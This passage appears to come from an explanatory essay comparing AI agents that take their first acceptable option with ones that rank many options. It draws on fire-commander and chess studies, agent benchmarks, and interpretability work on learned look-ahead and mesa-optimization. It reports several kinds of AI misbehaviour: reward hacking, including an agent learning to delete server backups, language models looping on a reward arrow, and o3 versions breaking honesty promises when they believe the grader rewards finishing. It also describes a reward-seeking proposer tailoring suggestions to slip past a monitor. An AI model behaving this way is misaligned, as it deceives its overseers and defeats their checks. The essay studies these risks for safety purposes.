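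The guarantee also weakens over many steps. If a single bad action can cause a disaster, the risk at most adds up from step to step, as it did over 10,000 decisions. But if a disaster requires a long series of actions, the increases in each action's likelihood multiply. When 80% of suggestions pass the check, each passing action becomes 1.25 times as likely as it would be under the proposer alone, so any particular series of 50 passing actions becomes 1.25⁵⁰, or about 70,000, times as likely. The earlier example of an agent that rents servers and then copies its own files onto them is a short version of such a series. Designers could avoid the multiplication by drawing whole plans from the proposer and checking each plan once, but many tasks require the agent to see the result of one step before planning the next.

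### Aiming for a range

Quantilizers still prefer higher scores. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and Oliver, 2024) describes an agent without that preference. Its goal is an *aspiration*, a range of acceptable results, which can cover several quantities at once. For example, the agent might aim to buy ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each. It doesn't have to make any quantity as large or as small as possible.

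The agent plans with a world model in four steps:

1. Work out which average results it could achieve from the current situation.
2. Choose an action, or a random mixture of actions, that keeps the aspiration within reach.
3. Act and see what happens.
4. Set a new aspiration for the rest of the task, so that the average over all possible outcomes still falls in the original range. Then go back to step 2.

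If the original aspiration is achievable, the method guarantees that the agent meets it on average. There are usually many ways to meet it, so the agent can favor more cautious actions. A maximizing agent can do this only when several actions tie for the highest score.

Accepting only scores within a range helps when the largest errors have the highest scores, because the range has an upper limit. In the evaluator B example, rejecting every score above 10 would have caught all the errors without rejecting any accurate scores, which were all far below 10. This check would miss an overrated action with an ordinary score.

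However, the method from Dima and colleagues guarantees only that the average result meets the aspiration. Suppose the aspiration is to free between 50 and 80 GB on the server. An agent that deletes the backups one time in eight and otherwise does nothing frees 50 GB on average, so it meets the aspiration. The designers can rule this out by adding a second aspiration of exactly zero lost data, but they have to think of it in advance. They can also have the agent prefer actions with predictable results. Either way, the method needs a world model that gives the probability of every result of every action, and nobody has one for a company's server.

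## How good the first option is, and what comparing more adds

Limiting how hard an agent selects among options also limits what it can achieve. If a safer agent fails at many more tasks, companies will probably use a less safe one. So it matters how much an agent loses by taking the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best one. Psychologists have studied this in people for decades, and engineers have tested it on language-model agents since 2024.

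### What fire commanders do

Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders and identified 156 decision points, moments when a commander could have acted differently. At 127 of them, the commander recognized a familiar type of situation and did what it usually calls for. At another 11, the commander had to invent a response to an unfamiliar situation. The commanders compared two or more options at only 18 decision points, just under 12%. Eight of those 18 came from a single disaster at an oil pumping station, which took almost a week to contain and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with.

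A fire commander's first idea can draw on a lot of knowledge. At a chemical plant fire, one commander first used water to cool the nearby storage tanks so that they wouldn't explode. He watched the steam and heat waves coming off them and switched to foam when they looked cool enough. A novice might have started with foam, the usual choice for burning chemicals, or used foam and water together, which would have diluted the foam.

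The 12% figure depends partly on what counts as a decision. Commanders often insisted that they hadn't made one, so the interviewers looked for an alternative themselves, sometimes one that only a novice would consider. They counted each of these moments as a decision made without comparison, which lowers the share of decisions that involved comparing options. But the researchers also chose difficult incidents and asked about comparisons before any other way of deciding, both of which should have raised the share.

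The commanders also had to remember, often months later, what had gone through their minds in less than a minute. The researchers didn't formally test whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. They also didn't study whether the decisions were correct, so we can't tell from the interviews whether the commanders would have done better by comparing more options.

Commanders with more time do compare more. Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, studied 17 commanders who were managing a large forest fire, and found that they compared options at 45% of 110 decision points. A typical decision took between five minutes and an hour, compared with about a minute in the earlier study. (The 1990 study counted a decision as a comparison even if the commander also used other strategies, so the two shares aren't strictly comparable.)

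The commanders also compared options more often in areas where they had less experience. They did so in 61% of decisions that involved other people and organizations, and in 38% of decisions within their own jobs, such as where to build a fire line. Taynor and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which novice fire commanders weighed options more often than experienced ones.

One crew leader at the forest fire made one decision without comparing options and another by comparing them, both on the same day. When a scout reported smoke below his 80 people, he immediately ordered them down to a creek. There, he spent several minutes weighing whether to stay. The cliff beside them had nothing on it that could burn, but burning logs could roll off the top onto the crew. A scout found a more open spot downstream, and the leader moved everyone there.

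### Taking the first option

The psychologists Johnson and Raab argued in *Take The First* (2003) that experienced people think of their best options first. Later options then tend to be worse, and a longer list gives people more chances to switch to a bad one. If so, fire commanders may have a reason besides hurry to skip comparison. Johnson and Raab had handball players come up with options in a realistic game situation and then choose among them. Strategies that produced fewer options led to better and more consistent choices.

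This doesn't prove that long lists cause bad choices. Some players may have short lists because they saw the right pass immediately and had little reason to keep looking.

The first option is more trustworthy when it comes from an expert. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) compared intuition with analysis in basketball and in authenticating designer handbags, two tasks that are hard to break into parts. Intuition did better relative to analysis when people knew the subject well.

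When someone else supplies the options, the effect of having more of them varies widely. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, a 2022 chess study by Zoltán Medvegy and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis of 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants, in which the effect ranged from very helpful to very harmful.

### Chess players who think again

Chess is a good place to test first ideas because a computer can evaluate every move. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave players five minutes to find the best move in a position while thinking aloud, then compared the first move each player mentioned with the move the player finally chose. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) reports that final moves were significantly better than first moves, for stronger and weaker players alike, and that the improvement was greatest in difficult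 positions.

The players often changed their minds:

| Positions | Stronger players who kept their first move | Weaker players who kept their first move |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73% | 50% |
| Difficult | 22% | 25% |

*Intuition in chess* points out that players usually study a position for a couple of minutes before they suggest anything, so the first move a player mentions isn't necessarily a snap judgment. An instant choice might have been worse, and then the benefit of thinking would be even larger.

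Medvegy and colleagues gave 34 chess players 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates, and four more minutes to make a final choice. The two weaker groups chose better moves with the extra time, but the masters did not. The masters' first candidate was better than their second and third. However, the study had only ten masters and four positions, and the difference between the groups in how much the extra time helped was not statistically significant.

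Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 players, most of them well below master level. The players' first options weren't clearly better than their later ones, which suggests that taking the first option is reliable only for real experts. But their instant choices were no worse than their final ones. If a player's options are all about equally good, generating more may not help much.

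Vidulich and Tsang compared 104 pairs of tournament games by 20 grandmasters. One game in each pair allowed about three minutes per move, and the other was a blitz game with about 7.5 seconds per move. They measured, in pawns, how much worse each move was than the best move a chess program could find. The average loss per move was 0.20 pawns in the slow games and 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 grandmasters did worse in blitz. This is fairly convincing evidence that even the best players gain from time to think.

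Whether the loss is large depends on the competition. When Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played several masters and grandmasters at once, his performance rating fell from 2750 to 2646. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon considered this a small drop and concluded that his strength came mostly from intuition. Critics replied that 2646 would have ranked him around 60th in the world.

But a player can use extra time to examine one move more deeply instead of comparing more moves. Klein and colleagues note that the grandmasters in a classic study by Adriaan de Groot would choose a favourite move and explore it more and more deeply. A player who finds a flaw in that move and switches to another is still following the propose-and-check procedure. The chess results therefore support checking the first idea carefully, but they don't show that a player needs to score a whole list of moves.

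### When a longer list helps

A simple calculation shows why comparison can help with one task and hurt with another. Suppose every action is either right or wrong, and let

- *p* be the chance that the first suggestion is right,
- *c* be the chance that the list contains at least one right action, and
- *d* be the chance that the evaluator picks a right action when the list contains one.

An agent that takes its first suggestion without a check succeeds with probability *p*. An agent that compares the whole list succeeds with probability *c · d*. Comparing is better when

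d > p / c

The figures below are invented.

| Task | First suggestion right (p) | List contains a right action (c) | Accuracy needed (d) | Success from comparing if d = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 95% | 95% | 76% |
| Difficult | 20% | 60% | 33% | 48% |

With the same evaluator, comparing many options more than doubles the success rate on the difficult task but lowers it on the familiar one. When the proposer is expert, the evaluator must be very accurate to improve on it, because most suggestions are already good and the evaluator can wrongly reject them. In practice, an evaluator may well be more accurate on familiar tasks, which would reduce the loss.

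A check can provide the same benefit without ranking. If the check never makes a mistake, an agent that checks the same list one option at a time and stops at the first that passes also succeeds with probability *c*, usually after evaluating fewer options. Ranking then helps only if several options are acceptable and some are better than others. On the server, for example, compressing the old logs was only slightly better than clearing the cache.

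Real checks make mistakes, which can be a reason to rank plans. An evaluator may not be able to tell whether a plan is good enough, but may still be able to tell which of two plans is better.

### Language-model agents that compare

In 2024, Koh and colleagues gave web agents a tree search. The agent tried actions on the actual website, scored the pages it reached, and went back to the most promising one. This works on a test site, but an agent can't undo sending an email. WebDreamer, another web agent, therefore predicts the results of actions before taking one. It uses best-of-n at each step. One language model proposes several actions, predicts what each would lead to, sometimes several steps ahead, and scores them, and the agent takes the action with the highest score.

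*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) improved on this method in three ways. Its agent looks up relevant passages in software manuals and uses them to predict and judge results. It writes out each imagined sequence in one go, which takes fewer calls to the model. It also ranks the candidates against each other, because separate scores were often too crude to distinguish plausible actions.

In one example, an agent was asked to insert a screenshot at the cursor. It lost the cursor's position and got stuck when it didn't have the manuals. When it did, it used the "Insert Image" command and kept the cursor's position.

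The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on part of OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One action per step | 59.1% | 29 million |
| One action per step, with manuals | 60.4% | 31 million |
| WebDreamer | 62.1% | 205 million |
| R-WoM | 67.8% | 69 million |

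WebDreamer read seven times as much text as the single-action agent and gained three percentage points, which is only about three tasks because there were fewer than 90. R-WoM gained almost nine points with a little over twice the input. The manuals and simulations together helped much more than either did alone.

Mei and colleagues also tested tasks for which they had no suitable manuals, so R-WoM used instructions that a language model had written from recordings of other tasks. R-WoM still did about 3.5 points better than the single-action agent with all three models they tried, while WebDreamer did slightly worse than that agent with two of them.

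Using a better model to propose actions made more difference than comparing options. On the tasks with manuals, the single-action agent completed 29% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 59% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Comparing options with R-WoM added 9.7 points for the older model and 8.7 for the newer one. Comparison still helped the newer model almost as much, perhaps because that model was also better at predicting and judging results.

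Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a more modest gain in *Computer-Using World Model*. They trained a separate world model to predict the next screenshot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. In one task, an agent had to password-protect an Excel workbook. It considered several places to click, looked at the predicted screen for each, and chose "Protect Workbook". Across agents built on four language models, the predicted screenshots raised task completion by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points.

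### How accurate the evaluator must be

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) tested how the benefit of planning depends on the evaluator. It compared tree search with re-ranking, which is essentially best-of-n, and with iterative correction, in which the agent revises its answer using the evaluator's feedback.

Iterative correction and tree search needed an evaluator that was at least 90% accurate to do much better than re-ranking. When a language model was the evaluator, the gain in accuracy often didn't justify the extra computation. Iterative correction resembles a propose-and-check agent that revises its plan, so a weak evaluator is a problem for that kind of agent as well as for tree search.

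Tree search is sensitive to the evaluator's errors partly because it uses the evaluator many times. If a task requires five choices in a row, and the evaluator gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. At 98% accuracy per choice, that rises to 90%. These figures are only a rough guide, because a search can recover from some mistakes by going back.

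The language models that Mei and colleagues tested were near this threshold on short predictions and far below it on long ones. When they showed a model two screens and asked which would follow an action, it was right 77% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. When they asked which of two sequences of screens was more likely to lead to success, it was right 84% to 87% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50% on both tests.

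Planning a whole task was much harder. Without manuals, only 50% to 65% of the models' plans matched the correct procedure, compared with 85% to 95% when the models were given relevant passages from the manuals. The same weakness appeared when the agents simulated more steps ahead. WebDreamer's success rate stopped improving and then fell beyond two steps, while R-WoM did best at about three.

More information about a predicted result doesn't always help the evaluator. Guan and colleagues gave four agents a written description of the predicted change along with the predicted screenshot. All four did worse than with the screenshot alone, and two did worse than with no world model. The researchers suspect that the text and the screenshot sometimes contradicted each other, or that errors in one added to errors in the other.

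### Which tasks reward comparison

Comparison is most useful when the first suggestion is often wrong, a mistake has serious consequences, and the agent can predict how its options differ. In the 2022 chess experiment, extra time improved moves in tactical positions, where one mistake can lose the game. It made no clear difference in strategic positions, where players pursue long-term plans and have fewer chances to make a large error.

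In software, Guan and colleagues found predictions especially useful for actions that open a menu, dialog box or side panel. These actions change little on the screen but determine what the agent can do next. Predictions also help an agent notice when an action would return it to the screen it is already on, so it can avoid repeating steps. For routine steps, such as typing the next word of a sentence, listing alternatives mostly adds work.

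People seem to adjust their thinking time without being told to. According to *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, chess players tend to think for longer when further calculation is worth more.

Mei and colleagues built a version of R-WoM that does something similar. It proposes one action when the next step is clear, and several only when it is stuck or its earlier actions have failed. If the candidates are variants of one another, it doesn't simulate them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this version ran 84% fewer simulations than the full version and completed 66.4% of tasks. It kept about five-sixths of the full version's gain while using only 9% more input than an agent that never compares options.

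These agents therefore lost little on most steps by considering only one action. But Mei and colleagues measured task completion, not damage. An agent that compares options only when it is stuck may start comparing just when the harmless options have run out, as happened on the server whose cache was already empty.

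## Whether an agent that proposes one action is still searching

An agent that proposes a single action may still have compared several. A trained network does a great deal of calculation before it outputs a suggestion, and some of that calculation could consist of generating options, predicting their results and picking one. A propose-and-check agent might therefore contain a compare-and-rank agent. The designers would not have written the inner agent's objective or limited how far it searches, and they might not know it exists.

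### How training could produce a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named this worry *mesa-optimization*. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score highly on an objective the system represents. Training fits this definition because it searches through possible settings of a network for ones that do well on the training task. If the trained network also does its own search, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below".

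Nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designer did that search earlier.

A mesa-optimizer's objective can also differ from the one its designers used in training. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors, and every door in its training mazes is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and its training scores would be the same either way. In a building with blue doors, an agent that had learned to look for red things might skilfully navigate to a fire extinguisher instead of a door.

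Chess shows why training might favour a network that searches. There are far too many positions to learn a separate response to each, but one method of looking ahead works in all of them. Hubinger and colleagues express this in a simple formula for how much optimization goes into each situation:

optimization per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

Here P is the total optimization that training can do, N is the number of situations that need different behaviour, and x is how much optimization the network itself does in each one. Training uses f(x) of P to produce a network that can do that much.

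Suppose training has P = 1,000 units of optimization power, and it takes 500 of them to produce a network that searches and adds 10 units of its own in each situation. With 10 situations, a network that doesn't search gets 1,000/10 = 100 units for each, while one that searches gets 500/10 + 10 = 60. With 1,000 situations, the network that doesn't search gets 1 unit for each, and the one that searches gets 10.5. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the formula rests on questionable simplifications, but it suggests that hidden search is most likely in agents that have to handle a wide variety of situations.

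"Risks from Learned Optimization" also suggests that a search written into the program, like AlphaZero's, might reduce the need for the model to learn its own search during training. If so, designers who remove an explicit search to make an agent safer could make it more likely that the model learns a hidden one they can't inspect.

### Looking ahead in chess

In 2019 this was mostly theory. Researchers have since looked inside several networks, starting with Leela Chess Zero. Like AlphaZero, Leela normally uses a network to guide a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched off the tree search and studied the network alone. The network reads a position once and gives a probability for each move.

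In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The network outputs only the knight move. To find out whether it had taken the rook move into account, the researchers used the fact that this network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. They ran three tests on about 22,500 puzzles:

- **Swapping numbers between positions.** They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position with a different best move, then copied the numbers for one square from the altered position into the original. This is called *activation patching*. When they did it in a middle layer for the square of the player's *next* move (h4 in the example), the average effect was like cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The most important of the unrelated squares had an effect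 more like a cut to 37%.
- **Cutting a connection.** One part of the network often passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the earlier one. Setting that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, had an effect like a cut from 50% to 18% or worse in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- **Reading out the later move.** They trained a small program, called a *probe*, to predict the player's next move from the network's internal numbers. It named the right destination square 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they used an untrained network.

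So the network's choice of move depends on anticipating its own later move. The experiments used only puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, so the result may not hold for ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also point out that they followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined that question using 609 puzzles in which the same network was split about evenly between two first moves, each with its own follow-up. Disrupting the square of one line's follow-up often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it were comparing the two. Cruz couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching, though, and found that the network's look-ahead was already weak by the seventh move.

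A network that finds a good move internally doesn't always play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela's chess network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the winning move but the final output replaced it, usually with a quieter one. The network's look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. When the researchers reduced its bias toward safe play, it chose the winning move in 71.7% of them.

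A learned habit can override an internal search, which supports the hope that an agent trained on careful behaviour will stay careful. But the rejected move was still inside the network, and a fairly simple intervention brought it out. If an agent's habits were suppressing a harmful plan in the same way, further training that weakened those habits might lead the agent to act on it.

### Choosing between routes in Sokoban

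The clearest evidence of an agent comparing options comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without being given a world model or a search procedure.

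The researchers trained probes to read, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it and from which side the agent would next step onto it. Together, the probes' outputs formed a map of the agent's plan. To test whether the agent used this plan, the researchers built 200 levels in which it could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. With changes to the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of levels and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6%. With random patterns of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

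The plans also improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting. In some levels, the agent seemed to plan a route, find it blocked, and switch to another, but the researchers had only individual examples of this.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a network of the same design makes its choice. The network extends possible paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the dead end. Where two paths conflict, the more active one suppresses the other.

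To test this last step, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes for one box. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one took over within two steps. When they removed the connections through which the routes suppress each other, both stayed active. They found the same mechanism in four more networks they had trained separately.

An observer of this agent sees one move at a time, but the network has compared alternatives before selecting it. Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer, and its objective differs from the one in training. Training deducted 0.1 points for each step, so the agent should have learned to value short routes, but the strength of a path inside the network doesn't depend on its length. The network usually selects short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent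 choose the longer of two routes. This unintended mismatch is harmless in Sokoban.

### Planning a rhyme

Language models are much larger than these networks and harder to analyze. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended its second line with "rabbit". Patterns in the model that the researchers had linked to "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

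They then suppressed those patterns and added one for "green". The change affected the last word only when they made it at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In 25 other poems, adding a chosen word this way made the model end the line with it 70% of the time. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or their method may miss some plans.

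Later experiments suggest that such planning depends on the model:

- *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) changed the patterns for rhymes in models of several sizes. In models with 8 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), this altered the earlier words of the line more than ordinary random variation did. In models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, it didn't.
- Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models. However, only one model, Gemma-3-27B, used that information. The others kept referring back to the rhyme word in the line before.
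- Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested small models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, replacing everything the model had stored at the line break with the contents from a poem with another rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.
- *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, after steering at the end of the previous line changed both the rhyme and the words before it.

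The last result seems to contradict the two before it. One possible reason is that steering can push a model harder than its own activity normally would. Steering may show that a model can follow a plan it is given, even if it wouldn't have made one. Probes find information whether or not the network acts on it, which makes them useful but, as Ma and Rui's result shows, is also a reason for caution.

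This is good evidence that some language models anticipate a word several steps ahead, but much weaker evidence that they compare options. Claude had two candidates for its rhyme, but nobody showed that it predicted how each line would turn out and chose the better one. These experiments also don't cover models that write out their reasoning before they act, which can compare options in that text without any hidden mechanism.

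### Errors that training builds into the first suggestion

An agent can also make the same choices as one that compares and ranks many options, without searching when it acts. This is possible because reinforcement learning can train its proposer to suggest whatever the evaluator overrates.

The server example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that each round of training multiplies every action's probability by its score from the original evaluator, which counts only gigabytes, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Real training methods are more complicated, but they also shift probability toward actions that score higher.

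| Rounds of training | Clear the cache | Compress old logs | Delete audit logs | Delete backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 41% | 19% | 15% | 25% |
| 2 | 15% | 7% | 12% | 66% |
| 3 | 3% | 2% | 5% | 91% |

After two rounds, deleting the backups is the agent's typical action. It considers only that option, checks that this would free more than 50 GB, and goes ahead. A check that most suggestions pass hardly changes the proposer's probabilities, but that doesn't make the agent safe when the proposer already suggests deleting the backups nine times out of ten.

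Developers would probably notice an agent that kept deleting backups in training, but they are more likely to miss subtler errors. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on small grid puzzles in which the agent sees one reward while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. In one puzzle, a boat is supposed to follow arrows around a circuit. GPT-5-mini, which had no training on the puzzle, ended up stepping on and off a single arrow to keep collecting the reward.

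The researchers then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to earn the visible reward. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. Çağatan and Zhao think the models were too competent at the start, so they quickly found a way to earn reward and settled on it before trying the safer alternative. Prompts that encouraged exploration didn't fix this, and neither did larger models. Stopping at the first acceptable option can therefore be a problem during training as well as afterwards.

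### Learning what the grader wants

Training on scores may also teach a model to aim for high scores, like the evaluation-child in Turner's story. Such a model is hard to recognize because it behaves like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards the right things.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, and they measure it as follows:

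1. Make two copies of a model.
2. Train one copy on invented documents which say that the grader rewards one thing and the developers want another. Train the second copy on documents that reverse the two.
3. Give both copies the same task.
4. Measure how far their behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference.

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might have disbelieved it or realized it was being tested.

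They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish the work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task |
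|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 24% | 40% |
| Late in the run | 9% | 87% |

The late version could be much more honest than the early one or much less, depending on what it predicted would be rewarded. Across 14 coding tests with trivial preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preference over a user's or developer's as training went on. When the documents gave two other authorities conflicting preferences, the results changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, not just to instructions in general.

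These were unfinished versions of o3, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The experiment also doesn't show that the model searches internally, because a model could learn to do what graders reward out of simple habit. But it weakens Turner's hopeful point that rewarding a network doesn't necessarily give it the aim of collecting rewards, because in this run, more training on rewards made the model's behaviour depend more on what it believed would earn them.

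This matters for propose-and-check agents because Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model at work as a kind of grader. A reward-seeking proposer could tailor each single suggestion to pass the check, so nearly all of them would pass. The agent would then appear to be under very little selection pressure, even though the proposer had already selected actions for their likelihood of passing.

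### Drifting toward a single quantity

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models avoid the runaway maximizing that people usually associate with reinforcement learning agents. They had the models manage simple simulations that required balance over many steps. In one, the model had to use a renewable resource without exhausting it. In others, it had to keep one or more quantities near a target, as a body does with its temperature, or divide its effort among goals with diminishing returns.

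The models clearly understood what to do and often did it well for many steps. Then some ignored the targets and kept increasing a quantity, and some stopped balancing several goals and maximized just one. Because the failures kept resembling those of a runaway maximizer, Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models weren't simply losing track of the task.

As with the bottle cap, the behaviour doesn't reveal the mechanism. The researchers also saw models start imitating their own earlier actions, and a model that keeps copying its last few moves could push a quantity upward without searching for anything. An agent can therefore behave like a maximizer without an explicit search or an instruction to maximize, and the result is much the same for the person relying on it.

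Checking beforehand whether an action would take a quantity past its upper limit would catch the drift early. It would not be enough to check only whether the action raised the score, since every step does.

### What the check can still do

Hidden search does not make the two designs equivalent. A network that answers in one pass does a fixed amount of computation for each decision, and the searches that researchers have found inside such networks are small. Leela's network looks a few moves ahead along a line of play, and the Sokoban network chooses among routes on a small board. An explicit search like AlphaZero's can run for as long as its operator allows, so leaving it out removes a good deal of selection. The advantage shrinks if the proposer can write out long chains of reasoning before it answers.

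How an agent learned to propose actions matters more for safety than how many it proposes. An agent that learned from careful people is safer than one that learned from scores, and one that learned by copying a searcher carries the results of that search. Leela's developers trained the chess engine's network this way, on moves that a tree search had preferred. The network also learned to look ahead, even though Leela already had a search built in.

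A check protects against an agent like this only if the check doesn't share the agent's errors. On the server, the original evaluator approves everything the agent has learned to suggest over three rounds of training. The repaired evaluator rejects both harmful actions, so the backups are safe, but it approves only about 4% of the agent's suggestions. If the agent can make two suggestions before it has to ask someone, it finds an acceptable action only about 9% of the time.

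Retraining the proposer, with a different evaluator from the one that checks its proposals, would be safer than allowing more draws. With 50 draws, the agent succeeds about 89% of the time, but it also has 50 chances to propose something the repaired evaluator gets wrong.

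## Which kind of agent is easier to predict

If the owners of a server can predict what an agent will do, they can retrain it, add a rule, or keep it off the server before it does any damage. They may be able to predict which action the agent will take next, or only the final outcome.

### The next move and the final result

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict which way the friend will go at each intersection, but you are confident that you will reach the airport. You would be just as confident if the friend lived somewhere else and had to take a completely different route.

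Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes the same state of mind about chess. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a greater-than-human mind. His editor rejected it and said nobody could write such a story.

Deep Blue was the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict its every move, you could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they gave up the ability to predict its moves when they made it so strong. They still knew it would try to win, and they could expect it to beat them.

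Suppose you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each move in every position, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your predictions about the next move would be the same for both programs, but you would expect a much easier game against RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely probably has a merit you missed if Deep Blue plays it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

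Predicting the result this way requires knowing what the agent is trying to achieve and believing that it is good enough to succeed. The moves themselves become predictable again in very simple games. For example, anyone who knows the best moves in tic-tac-toe can predict a perfect player fairly well.

### What the owner of the server can foresee

A propose-and-check agent that starts with the most typical action is easy to predict one step ahead. Anyone who has watched it for a week will expect it to clear the cache. The total space it will free is harder to predict, because it stops at the first action that frees enough and may give up if nothing familiar works.

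By contrast, a strong compare-and-rank agent's results are easier to predict than its actions. Suppose it can choose among thousands of commands instead of four. The owner can't guess which ones it will use, but can safely predict that the disk will be nearly empty afterwards. If someone has already cleared the cache, the agent will find another way to free space.

However, this prediction covers only what the evaluator scores. The original evaluator counts gigabytes, so the owner can predict that there will be a lot of free space, but not whether the backups will survive. This problem doesn't arise in chess because winning is the only outcome that matters.

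Predicting the result is enough if the evaluator covers everything people care about. When the evaluator leaves something out, any damage will probably occur there, so the owner needs to foresee the agent's actions or at least their side effects. Few evaluators outside games are complete, so predicting actions is usually more useful for safety than predicting results.

Predictable actions can still be harmful. After three rounds of training on the original scores, the proposer suggested deleting the backups nine times out of ten, so its behavior was very predictable. But an owner who tries such an agent on a spare server will discover this habit almost immediately and can decide not to use it.

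### Programs that play like people

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) tested how often different chess programs chose the same move as the human player in games from the website Lichess. It sorted the players into nine groups by rating, from 1100 (weak) to 1900 (strong club level), with about 500,000 test positions in each.

Stockfish, which relies on a deep search, matched the human move 33% to 41% of the time. Leela, the open-source version of AlphaZero, reached 46% at best. The researchers then trained Maia, a set of networks of Leela's type, on 12 million human games per group. Maia chose moves without any search and matched the human move up to 52.9% of the time.

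Websites often create easier chess opponents by limiting how far Stockfish looks ahead, but these limited versions were no better at predicting weak players' moves. Of the Stockfish versions, the strongest was the best at predicting almost all players. Each Maia network, however, was best at predicting players close to the level it had learned from. Adding a small tree search to Maia made it 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate at predicting human moves.

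These figures show how well programs predict people, whereas an agent's owner needs to predict a program. They are still relevant if people expect an agent to do roughly what a person would do, which seems plausible for familiar tasks. Even then, Maia failed to predict the human player's move almost half the time. *Maia-2* (2024), which describes an improved version, found that bad moves are harder to predict than good ones because they are more random. This is unfortunate for safety because owners most want to foresee mistakes.

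### Search that stays close to human play

Maia's results suggest that search makes an agent stronger but less human. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that a small amount of search can make it both stronger and *more* human. Their agent looks for the choice probabilities π that maximize

expected score of π − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

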